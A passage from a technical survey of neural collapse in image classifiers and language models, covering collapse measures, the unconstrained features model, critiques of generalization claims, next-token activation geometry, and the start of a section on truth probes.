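- **Alignment.** The weight vector $w_c$ of each class approaches a multiple of that class's centred mean, with the same multiple for all classes.
- **Nearest-mean decisions.** The network's choices approach those of the nearest-class-mean classifier, on test images as well.

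Papers usually label these properties NC1 to NC4 and call the equally spaced arrangement a *simplex equiangular tight frame*. The centred class means sum to zero, which determines the angle $\theta$ between each pair. For $C$ equally spaced vectors of length 1, expanding the squared length of their sum gives $0=C+C(C-1)\cos\theta$, so $\cos\theta=-1/(C-1)$. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and with ten, every pair is about 96 degrees apart.

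Papyan and colleagues prove that alignment and nearest-mean decisions follow from variability collapse and equal spacing. The proof is shortest for squared-error loss. With fixed activations, the best weights are then

$$W=\tfrac1C M^\top\Sigma_T^{\dagger},$$

where the columns of $M$ are the centred class means and $\dagger$ marks the *pseudoinverse*, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is nonzero and gives zero in the rest. (The formula resembles the Fisher direction, with the total covariance in place of the within-class covariance.) Without scatter, $\Sigma_T=\Sigma_B=MM^\top/C$, and the formula reduces to $W=M^\dagger$. For equally spaced means, $M^\dagger$ is a multiple of $M^\top$, so the weight vectors are multiples of the class means. Because the means have equal lengths, the highest score then belongs to the nearest one.

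In 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, test accuracy was higher at the last epoch than when the training error first reached zero. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, where DenseNet's accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Papyan and colleagues concluded that collapse improves generalization, but their comparison favours the last epoch because they chose each learning rate for low test error at that epoch. Longer training also changes much besides within-class variation.

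### The trace measure of collapse

Papyan and colleagues tracked variability collapse with the quantity

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the scatter within classes, and multiplying by $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ divides it by the separation between the class means, direction by direction. An ordinary inverse of $\Sigma_B$ doesn't exist when the network has more dimensions than classes, because $C$ centred means span at most $C-1$ dimensions. If the means vary along perpendicular directions $v_k$, with variance $\beta_k$ in each, the measure equals

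$$\frac1C\sum_{k}\frac{v_k^\top\Sigma_Wv_k}{\beta_k}.$$

Each term is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, along one direction. There are usually $C-1$ terms, so dividing by $C$ gives roughly their average. The two-class example from the first section has only the direction $(1,0)$, with a variance of 4 within classes and 1 between them, so the measure is $4/2=2$. The scatter along the $y$ axis does not enter. (For two classes with the same covariance, the measure is always twice the directional CDNV.)

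The division also removes the effect of scale. If all of a network's activations became ten times smaller and its last-layer weights ten times larger, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)$ would fall a hundredfold, but the network's decisions and the trace measure would stay the same.

Some papers instead use the plain ratio $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$, which is 8 in the example. Like CDNV, it counts scatter that has no effect on the classifier, a drawback that *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a case study on textures, also points out. Values from papers that use different measures are therefore not comparable.

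The term "collapse" also covers a wide range of values. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) puts the measure in the 2020 experiments at about $10^{-4}$ for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. The ImageNet value was still falling with training, but a value above 1 means that, in an average direction, the activations varied more within classes than between them.

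### Why training shrinks the scatter

The usual explanation comes from a simplified problem, the *unconstrained features model*. It treats the last-layer activation of each training image as a free vector that training can place anywhere, and leaves out the layers that compute it. Real networks normally train with *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In the earlier layers this limits the activations indirectly, so the model replaces it with a direct penalty on their squared length. Training then minimizes

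$$\frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i,c}\Big[\mathcal L(Wh_{i,c}+b,\,c)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h_{i,c}\rVert^2\Big]+\tfrac{\lambda'}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ set the strength of the penalties.

Replacing every activation in class $c$ with the class mean $\mu_c$, while keeping $W$ and $b$ fixed, can't raise the average loss, because cross-entropy is convex in the scores and the scores are linear in the activation (the *LEACE* proof uses Jensen's inequality in the same way). The average squared length of the activations in the class is $\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c)$, and the replacement removes the second term. Any solution with within-class variation can therefore be improved, so at the minimum every activation equals its class mean.

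The penalty matters because scatter within a class may not increase the loss. Suppose the scores depend only on the first coordinate, and two images of the same class have activations $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Moving both to $(3,0)$ leaves the loss unchanged but lowers the average squared length from 10 to 9.

This argument works for any convex loss but doesn't determine how the class means will be arranged. Proofs of equal spacing are longer. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, list ten papers that prove collapse in versions of this model. The arrangement can also depend on details of training. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, find that, with squared-error loss, a stronger penalty on the bias $b$ moves the uncentred means from equal spacing towards being mutually perpendicular. Perpendicular vectors of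 equal length become equally spaced again once their average is subtracted, so the two arrangements differ only in their offset from the origin.

Yang and colleagues note that the solution to this problem depends only on the labels, not the images. It would be the same if someone had assigned the labels at random, so collapse on training images can't guarantee that a network has learned anything useful about new images.

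### Collapse on new images

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) argues that researchers had confused collapse on training images with collapse on test images. It defines collapse in the limit of infinite training time, with the number of training images fixed. A strict definition of collapse on test images could require every activation to land on the point for its correct class. Since this would have to hold for training sets of any size, even a network trained on ten photographs would have to classify new ones as well as any classifier could. A weaker definition requires every test activation to land on one of the $C$ class points, whether or not it is the correct one.

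Hui and colleagues trained networks on five small-image datasets past zero training error and measured the plain ratio. The ratio fell close to zero on training images in many cases, though not for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. It stayed well above zero on test images in every case. They also tested the weaker requirement for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by grouping the test activations with K-means instead of by label. The resulting ratio was lower but still not close to zero.

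Hui and colleagues then varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the test ratio fell and the training ratio rose. The rise may only reflect when training stopped, since they expect the training ratio to eventually reach zero for every training set size.

Galanti, György and Hutter reported in 2021 that collapse extends to test images and even to new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that this is not collapse by their definition, which requires the test variance to vanish with a fixed number of training images. A theorem in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) helps reconcile the two positions. It shows that the within-class variance on the training images and on the population they come from differ by at most a quantity proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training images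 in the class. If the training variance goes to zero, the variance on new images may still be positive, but quadrupling the number of training images in the class halves the bound. The bound contains a constant, so the rate alone doesn't give the variance to expect from, say, 5,000 images per class.

Hui and colleagues also argue that collapse can remove information that a later task needs. If a network fully collapsed CIFAR-10's ten categories into two groups of five, its activations would take only two values, so no classifier using them could exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten categories.

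In a similar experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained to tell vehicles from animals, using four kinds of each. Copies saved at several points were then trained further to name all eight kinds. Copies with less within-class variation on the original training images reached lower test accuracy. These copies had generally trained for longer on the two-group task, so the reduced variation may not be the cause.

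### Recovering ten categories from five labels

Yang and colleagues tested how much information about finer categories remains after apparent collapse. They merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 with only the merged labels. Late in training, the trace measure for the merged classes fell towards zero and their means approached equal spacing, as in the 2020 experiments.

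Yet two airplanes still had closer activations, on average, than an airplane and a dog. To find out whether the original categories could be recovered, Yang and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Take the training activations of one merged class and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together.
2. Split the result into two clusters with K-means.
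3. Do this for all five merged classes, and treat the ten clusters as labels.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict these labels from the network's original activations.
5. Test it on the CIFAR-10 test images, matching clusters to category names in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

The classifier reached 93% accuracy on the ten original categories, close to that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the clusters had been unrelated to the original categories, a classifier that always identified the right merged class would have scored only about 50%. The procedure relied on knowing that each merged class has two parts. t-SNE plots can exaggerate gaps between groups, but the final classifier worked on the original activations, so its accuracy is not an artefact of the plot.

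The two clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs. In a reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split the images in each category between two labels. The activations first formed ten clusters, one for each original category, and only later separated into twenty. The structure of the images therefore shaped the activations earlier in training than the labels did.

Networks trained on merged labels do not always separate the original classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar things together, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, as did crabs and lobsters, though buses, pickup trucks and trains separated from the bicycles and motorcycles. Grouping the same categories at random gave much clearer clusters. VGG networks trained on merged CIFAR-10 labels did not show this separation at all.

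### How a small ratio leaves room for structure

The trace measure compares scatter within classes with the distance between classes. Whether two subgroups can be told apart depends on the distance between them relative to the scatter inside each one.

Suppose two merged classes have means 100 units apart. Each contains two equally large subgroups whose means are 1 unit apart along the same line, and each subgroup is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance within a merged class is $0.5^2+0.1^2=0.26$. The variance between the class means is $50^2=2500$, so the trace measure is $0.26/(2\times2500)$, or about 0.00005. But a threshold halfway between two subgroups is five standard deviations from each mean and misclassifies fewer than one activation in a million. If every activation's deviation from its class mean shrank by a factor of ten, the measure would fall a hundredfold,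 but the subgroups would be just as easy to separate.

Subgroups may also differ in directions perpendicular to the differences between the class means, and the trace measure doesn't count separation in those directions. With five merged classes, the measure covers at most four of the 512 dimensions in the last layer of a ResNet-18.

Subgroups within a class would disappear only under exact collapse, which training for a finite time doesn't reach. The unconstrained features model describes that limit, whereas Yang and colleagues measured networks that had not reached it.

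### Clusters inside classes and generalization

In an earlier paper, *Intraclass clustering*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021) asked whether networks that distinguish subgroups within a class also generalize better. They trained more than 500 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying eight settings such as learning rate, dropout and depth. Most networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy, so they differed mainly in how well they classified new images.

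For two of their measures, they trained networks on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 and measured how well single units, or whole layers, separated the five known subclasses in each. The other two measures don't need subclass labels. For a single unit, they divided the standard deviation of its values over one class by the standard deviation over the whole dataset, and averaged this over the 30 units with the highest ratios. For a layer, they made a similar comparison using the distances between activations.

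Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer ranked the networks by each measure and by test performance, then compared the rankings using a Kendall coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the superclass networks, the four measures had coefficients between 0.70 and 0.73. The best of several *sharpness* measures, which gauge how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights, had a coefficient of 0.47.

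Greater spread within classes therefore went with better generalization, which seems to conflict with the idea that collapse is beneficial. Comparing the measures across layers resolves much of this conflict. All four tended to rise with depth, but the two spread measures fell sharply in the penultimate layer, where Papyan and colleagues had looked for collapse. The subclass measures did not drop there because they compare distances within a class, so they change little when the whole class shrinks. A network can keep subgroups apart in its earlier layers and still draw each class together at the end. Hui and colleagues likewise found that, in a small network on MNIST, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer least.

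The correlation doesn't show that clustering improves generalization. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer computed the correlation separately for each setting they varied, which rules out some coincidences. But a setting such as data augmentation could improve test accuracy and increase clustering through separate mechanisms.

### Image networks since 2025

Recent studies show that many image networks don't collapse under ordinary training. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* notes that strong data augmentation, which Papyan and colleagues left out, adds within-class variation and works against full collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a ResNet-50 on the Waterbirds and CelebA image datasets. The collapse measure fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the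 standard number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out images were within a factor of ten of each other.

*The Sign Code* (2026) gives an example where the class means alone would be misleading. Feed-forward networks of many widths and depths were trained for 80 epochs on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. In the wide networks, the class means were almost equally spaced, but in most of the networks the scatter within classes still exceeded the scatter between them. In networks that were wide and deep enough, the classes could still be recovered from a binary code based on the signs of the activations.

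When a network collapses, the remaining scatter may not keep a stable pattern. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers and squared-error loss on four datasets. For each class, they computed the absolute correlation between every pair of units in a layer and kept the strongest links that join all the units into a tree. They then split each class randomly in half and compared the two halves' sorted link strengths. Correlations don't change when all deviations shrink by the same factor, so this comparison reflects the scatter's pattern, not its size. The last two columns give the difference between halves of the same class, divided by the difference between classes.

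| Dataset | Trace measure before training | Trace measure at the end | Relative difference between halves before training | Relative difference between halves at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

As the classes tightened, the correlation pattern differed more between the two halves of a class. Part of this increase may come from units that output zero for every image of a class, which made up 24 to 56% of the last hidden layer by the end of training. The increase remained on the first three datasets after Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto removed most such units. On CIFAR-100, removing them left only 161 of 4,096 units, too few to tell reliably whether the increase remained. They used a single random split per training run and did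 not test whether the remaining within-class variation still separates subgroups, which Yang and colleagues did test.

Very large sets of labels may also prevent collapse. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained on images of organisms from 952,000 classes. After extensive training, variation within species remained, in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. The paper gives the number of classes as one reason, since most theory of neural collapse assumes fewer classes than dimensions. Spacing 952,000 class means equally would require 951,999 dimensions, far more than such models have. The same limit applies to language models that choose among tens of thousands of next tokens.

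## Language models whose variation stays within each next token

A language model turns the text so far into an activation and then, like an image classifier, computes one score per class. The classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the correct class is the next token. Grouping last-layer activations by next token gives a class mean for "dog", another for the comma, and so on. The "dog" group contains an activation for every place in a corpus where "dog" comes next, so its scatter reflects how much the text before "dog" varies.

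### How next tokens differ from image labels

Researchers first saw neural collapse in classifiers that had few classes, equal numbers of examples per class and consistent labels, and that were trained past zero error. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that language modelling meets none of these conditions. They trained on TinyStories, 2.1 million children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which provide about 470 million next-token examples.

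The stories contain 29,233 distinct tokens. Wu and Papyan's widest models have 1,024 dimensions, so at most 1,025 class means can be equally spaced. The average token has about 16,000 examples, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000, so a few common tokens supply much of the data. Rare tokens also look less scattered than they are, because with $n$ examples the average squared distance from the sample mean is, on average, only $1-1/n$ times the true variance. A token that occurs once appears to have no scatter.

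The labels are inconsistent because the same text can continue in different ways. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma. The model computes the same activation each time, so the same vector usually belongs to the comma's class but sometimes to others. If all of these classes collapsed to their means, they would have to share the same mean.

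Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, note that a long context is very unlikely to appear twice in training with different continuations. A large enough network could in principle memorise the continuation of every unique context and collapse its classes on the training text, but most language models see their data only a few times and never get close to zero loss. A model that hasn't memorised its training text has to treat similar contexts similarly, even though they often continue differently.

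### Less relative scatter in better models

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, varying the width, the number of layers and epochs, and the strength of weight decay. For each model, they computed class means and variances on the training stories and compared them with the loss on held-out stories.

Scatter fell relative to the distances between means as models became wider, deeper or better trained, and width had more effect than depth. Across the 230 models, a straight-line fit on the logarithm of the paper's version of CDNV accounted for 92% of the variation in validation loss ($R^2 = 0.92$).

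Other aspects of collapse developed unevenly. The class means spread out more evenly over a sphere, but the angles between pairs of means became less equal as the models grew. The output vectors did not become aligned with the class means, although their alignment varied less across tokens in wider models. The models' predictions agreed more often with the nearest-class-mean classifier, but still only around 10 to 30% of the time.

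Larger models have lower loss for many reasons, so the 0.92 could arise without any direct link between scatter and loss. To check this, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of a two-layer, 768-dimensional model, changing only the order of the training data. They then ran a permutation test, shuffling the pairing of measurements and losses 10,000 times to see how often chance gives a correlation as strong as the observed one.

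| Property | $R^2$ with loss, 230 models | $R^2$ with loss, 21 copies | $p$-value, 21 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class variability | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| Even spread of means over a sphere | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Even alignment of output vectors with means | 0.69 | 0.00004 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest-class-mean classifier | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Wu and Papyan conclude that collapse may contribute to generalization in its own right. The evidence is thin for within-class variability, which had a $p$-value of 0.0485. They tested seven properties in this way, and correcting for seven tests lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.007. The evidence is better for the spread of the means and the agreement between classifiers, though it comes from one small architecture trained for a single epoch.

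### An extra power of distance

The published paper uses a modified CDNV. For two tokens $c$ and $c'$, Wu and Papyan computed

$$\frac{v_c+v_{c'}}{2\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^4},$$

with the fourth power of the distance in place of the second. They chose this version because it gives more weight to pairs of tokens that are easy to confuse. But it also makes the result depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation leaves the ordinary CDNV unchanged and divides this one by four. In their models, class means moved further from the global mean with more width and training, so the modified measure could have fallen even if the scatter had grown in proportion.

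Small values of this measure therefore don't imply tight classes. In a 12-layer model that Wu and Papyan trained for ten epochs, the measure averaged 0.00018. Two classes whose means are 150 units apart would have the same value if their activations typically lay about 300 units, or twice as far, from their class mean. An earlier version of the paper used the ordinary formula and also reported that variability falls with scale, so the extra power probably doesn't account for the whole trend, though it is unclear how much of the 0.92 depends on it.

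The extra power can produce nearly all of the apparent trend in larger models. The single-author July 2026 preprint cited in the first section for the figure of 79 to 91% describes an example from its author's earlier work. That work applied the modified measure to groups of related tokens in Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, and reported a 145-fold improvement from the smallest model to the largest. The smallest is 512 dimensions wide and the largest 4,096, and the squared ratio of these widths is already 64. With the ordinary CDNV, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

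### Three levels of variation

According to the preprint, scatter in language models stores contextual information that the model's predictions depend on. The preprint disputes the view that this scatter remains because training hasn't finished collapsing it.

The argument starts by splitting the variance three ways. The author sorts tokens into broad categories, either with K-means on their class means or by part of speech. Let $k$ be the category of token $c$, and let $m_k$ be the mean of all activations whose next token is in that category. An activation's deviation from the global mean is then

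$$h-\mu_G=(m_k-\mu_G)+(\mu_c-m_k)+(h-\mu_c).$$

This is the law of total variance applied twice, so the cross terms again average to zero. If token $c$ makes up a fraction $p_c$ of the text and category $k$ a fraction $\pi_k$, the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k\lVert m_k-\mu_G\rVert^2}_{\text{category}}+\underbrace{\sum_c p_c\lVert\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\rVert^2}_{\text{token identity}}+\underbrace{\sum_c p_c\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c)}_{\text{context}} .$$

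The category term measures the distances between categories such as nouns and verbs. The identity term measures how far the mean for "dog" lies from the mean for all nouns, and the context term measures the scatter of individual "dog" activations.

Across 14 models spanning a hundredfold range of sizes, context accounts for 79 to 91% of the variance, except in one degenerate model, where it accounts for 69%. Categories account for 4 to 12%. In OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the shares at the end of the main training run are 10.8% for category, 8.9% for token identity and 80.3% for context.

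These figures are compatible with a falling CDNV. If many equally common tokens each had scatter $v$ and their means were all a distance $d$ apart, the context share would be about $2v/(2v+d^2)$. Shares of 91% and 79% correspond to $v$ being about 5.1 and 1.9 times $d^2$. The CDNV, which is proportional to $v/d^2$, could therefore fall by more than half while context still accounted for 79% of the variance.

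Part of the scatter may come from tokens with several meanings. Wu and Papyan examined 15 homonyms, such as "bank" and "wave", and describe their centred means as much shorter than average. In their data, this holds for 13 of the 15, while the means for "date" and "match" are slightly longer than average. They attribute the short means to conflicting uses, which would pull the mean towards the centre. Token frequency could also contribute, since common tokens tend to have shorter centred means than rare ones in all 14 models of the later preprint.

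### Average angles that don't depend on learning

An earlier version of the preprint also claimed that the means of token categories become equally spaced. The claim was based on an average cosine of about $-0.10$ between the centred means of ten categories, close to the $-0.111$ of ten equally spaced vectors. The author later withdrew it because centring alone produces such an average.

Take any $K$ centred means $v_1,\dots,v_K$ of equal length $r$, whatever the angles between them. Their sum is zero, so expanding its squared length, as for equally spaced means, gives an equation for the average cosine $\overline{\cos\theta}$ over all pairs:

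$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_k v_k\Big\rVert^2=Kr^2+\sum_{j\ne k}v_j^\top v_k=Kr^2+K(K-1)\,r^2\,\overline{\cos\theta},$$

and therefore

$$\overline{\cos\theta}=-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With $K=3$, the average cosine is $-\tfrac12$, and every pair has that cosine. Since $v_3=-(v_1+v_2)$, comparing squared lengths gives $r^2=2r^2+2r^2\cos\theta_{12}$, so $\cos\theta_{12}=-\tfrac12$, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Any three centred means of equal length therefore form an equilateral triangle, whether or not the network has learned anything.

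With four means, the average cosine no longer determines the individual angles. The vectors $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ have two pairs with cosine $-1$ and four with cosine 0, which average to $-\tfrac13$. The vectors from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its vertices have the same average, but every pair has cosine $-\tfrac13$. In the preprint's data, random groupings of the same token means matched the ideal average at least as well as the real categories did.

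Because of the identity, the average cosine cannot be used as evidence of equal spacing, but the variation in cosines from pair to pair still can. Wu and Papyan found that this variation increased with scale in their models, which is evidence against equal spacing.

### A lower limit on scatter within a category

The preprint's main theoretical result says when a category can't collapse to a point. Suppose a category contains only two tokens, "he" and "she". Given that the next token is one of them, the model assigns "he" the probability

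$$q(h)=\sigma(u^\top h+\text{const}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. If $q$ were the same in every context, all activations in the category could sit at one point. If the choice depends on the context, $q$ has to vary, so $u^\top h$ has to vary, and the activations can't all coincide.

The theorem turns this into a number. Let $\bar q$ be the average of $q(h)$ over contexts, and let

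$$I=\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(h)\,\Vert\,\bar q\big)$$

be the information that the context gives about the choice. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $R$ is an upper limit on the length of $u$, then the average squared distance $D$ of the activations from their category mean satisfies

$$D\ \ge\ \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I .$$

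The proof has three steps:

1. For two outcomes, the divergence is at most $(q-\bar q)^2/\big(\bar q(1-\bar q)\big)$, so the variance of $q$ is at least $\bar q(1-\bar q)I$.
2. The curve $\sigma$ is never steeper than $\tfrac14$, so the variance of $u^\top h$ is at least 16 times the variance of $q$.
3. The variance of $u^\top h$ is at most $R^2$ times the total scatter $D$.

For example, suppose half of the contexts make "he" 90% likely and the other half make it 10% likely. Then $\bar q=0.5$ and $I=0.37$ (using natural logarithms), so the variance of $u^\top h$ must be at least 1.5. The actual variance is 4.8, because $u^\top h$ is always $\ln 9$ above or below its mean.

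The proof of the inequality covers only categories of two tokens. For larger categories the inequality is a conjecture, and the expected bound is much weaker. With about 500 tokens in a category, the constant would be 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than for two tokens. Shrinking the activations and enlarging the output vectors to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged but lowers both $D$ and its lower bound, as it does $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)$.

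More seriously for the dispute with Wu and Papyan, $D$ measures scatter within a category, whereas they measured scatter within a token. If every context made the choice between "he" and "she" nearly certain, all the "he" activations could be at one point and all the "she" activations at another. The inequality would still hold even though both tokens had collapsed.

Uncertain next-token predictions that vary with context prevent a token's activations from collapsing. In the 90/10 example, nine in ten occurrences of "he" come from the first kind of context and one in ten from the second, so the "he" class contains both values of $u^\top h$, with a variance of about 1.7. This argument is separate from the theorem.

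### Which part of the scatter tracks information

The author tested whether token means are more spread out within categories where the context matters more. In four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, this spread correlated positively with $I$ under all four ways of forming categories. With more than ten categories, the rank correlations were between 0.58 and 0.85. They were much weaker, at 0.27 to 0.36 for 50 categories, when the author replaced $I$ with the overall uncertainty about which token in the category comes next. The spread is therefore more closely related to how much the context narrows the choice than to how many tokens are plausible.

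Computing both quantities from the same model could create a correlation by itself, and three checks address this:

- When the author estimated the information from word counts in the corpus, the correlation was still 0.68 after controlling for uncertainty, frequency and number of tokens.
- With parts of speech as categories, the information in one model predicted the spread of means in another for all twelve ordered pairs of models.
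- Categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.83.

The pattern held at the final layer too, except in GPT-2, where a few coordinates of extreme magnitude dominate the variance.

The inequality is proved, so testing it directly adds little. It held for all 286 pairs of tokens tested. The variance of $u^\top h$ was typically 21 times the lower limit and had a rank correlation of 0.94 with $I$. But the variance and $I$ were both computed from the same values of $u^\top h$, so a strong correlation was likely anyway.

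The tests also show that the theory explains little of the variance. Only the spread of the token means consistently tracked the information, and that spread is part of the identity term, which makes up 8.9% of the variance in OLMo-2-1B. The scatter within tokens and the total scatter in a category did not track it consistently. The author suggests that the remaining scatter stores context for other parts of the prediction. This is plausible, since the activation has to determine a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but these tests don't establish it.

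### Clusters in data that has none

The author withdrew another result after comparing the activations with random data. K-means can produce categories with a much lower CDNV than random groupings even when the data has no clusters. The model's K-means categories had a CDNV hundreds of times lower than random groupings of the same tokens, but this does not show that the model had learned distinct categories.

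K-means with two groups splits 1,000 points from a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 near the middle. Each half has a variance of about 0.36, and the two means are about 1.6 apart, so the variance is about 0.14 times the squared distance between the means. If the points are instead split in half at random, each half has a variance of about 1 and the means typically differ by 0.063, so the variance is about 250 times the squared distance. The random split therefore has a CDNV well over a thousand times higher than the k-means split, even though the data has no separate clusters.

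The author tested how much of the effect came from language by applying the same procedure to Gaussian data with the same covariance as the token means. Over the full vocabulary, K-means improved on random groupings by a factor of 703 to 865 for the real data and 458 to 769 for the Gaussian data. Learned structure added a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 across the author's comparisons. This may understate its contribution, because distinct clusters would stretch the covariance along the lines between them, and the Gaussian data copies that covariance.

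The comparison affects how to interpret the 4 to 12% for categories, but not the arithmetic of the three-way split. K-means would find groups with a sizeable category share in any elongated cloud, so the share alone doesn't show that nouns and verbs form separate clusters in the model.

### Category structure over pretraining

The author also measured the variance shares at saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, using categories fixed in advance. The category share began at about 3% and rose abruptly between training steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15 to 21% within the first 512 steps, then fell to about 6% somewhere between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. This second rise was slight in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and absent in the 1-billion-parameter model, which the author cannot explain.

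For OLMo-2-1B, the author fixed four criteria before examining the trained checkpoints. The category share rose from 0.2% before training to 20.1% after about a billion tokens. It then fell to 8.3% at 21 billion tokens, rose to 12.4% by 1.3 trillion, and ended at 10.8%. The context share fell early on from 98.8% to 72.5%, then rose to 80.3%.

The results met three of the four criteria. The fourth required the CDNV between categories to worsen by a factor of at least 1.3 after its early minimum, but it worsened by a factor of only 1.21. Using parts of speech instead of K-means gave the same rise, fall and partial recovery, so the pattern doesn't depend on the clustering method.

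Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a similarly uneven course in the same two model families without using labels. They tracked *effective rank*, which, like the participation ratio, is a soft count of the directions in which activations vary. Effective rank first fell quickly, then rose substantially as the models' memorisation of short word sequences peaked. Nobody has yet compared these phases with the variance shares at each checkpoint.

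The early structure disappears in a small artificial language. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on 800 inputs, each with an arbitrary number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The networks had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

They compared the similarities between last-layer activations with two patterns. In one, similarity depended on how many attributes two inputs shared, and in the other, it depended only on whether they had the same label. Early in training, the activations resembled the first pattern, with red things closer to other red things. Later that resemblance weakened, and the activations moved towards the equal spacing of neural collapse, especially in larger networks.

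The artificial language has eight equally common labels, and each input has one correct answer, so the network can reach zero loss. Even at the end of training, a model of real text still has to use the context to choose among plausible words. This difference could explain why category structure partly returns in most of the Pythia models and in OLMo. But the language models also differ from Zhao and colleagues' networks in size, data and number of passes through the data, so the cause is uncertain.

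### Unfinished collapse or stored context

The two accounts agree on more than the preprint suggests. Wu and Papyan considered it highly improbable that language models would collapse completely. They studied the top layer of small models trained on children's stories and gave every pair of tokens equal weight, however rare the tokens were. The preprint mainly covers the second-to-last layer of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, uses text from Wikipedia, and weights tokens by frequency. Scatter within classes could shrink relative to the distances between class means in the first setting and still account for most of the variance in the second.

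The studies differ on whether less scatter is part of what makes a language model better. Wu and Papyan's evidence that it is consists of a correlation across 230 models, which mostly reflects size and training, and a much weaker correlation across 21 copies. In the Pythia models, by contrast, the CDNV between categories was lowest in the first thousand steps, at 3.1 to 4.9, and ended at 4.8 to 9.0, although the loss improved throughout. This is a good reason to doubt that continued training generally brings a language model closer to collapse, but the CDNV between individual tokens might behave differently.

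Wu and Papyan's paper appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. The preprint's author withdrew an earlier version before review, after finding that three of its claims were artefacts of measurement, and found a fourth problem while writing the current version. Publishing these errors makes the remaining results easier to judge. But the errors also show how easily this kind of analysis produces false positives, so the results need independent replication.

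The claim that the scatter stores useful context also lacks a causal test. One could shrink the deviations within each token along chosen directions and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. The preprint reports no such intervention, so it is unknown how much of the 79 to 91% the model uses.

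## Detecting true statements and hate speech from activations

A language model's activations differ depending on the next token, which is unsurprising because the model learns to predict that token. It is less obvious whether activations also differ by labels that people assign, such as whether a statement is true or a tweet is hateful.

### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, simple true and false statements about which countries cities are in, what Spanish words mean and how numbers compare. They recorded the activation at the end of each statement because swapping activations there changed whether the model then called the statement true.

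Their *mass-mean probe* scores an activation $x$ by projecting it on the difference of means:

$$\theta^\top x,\qquad \theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}.$$

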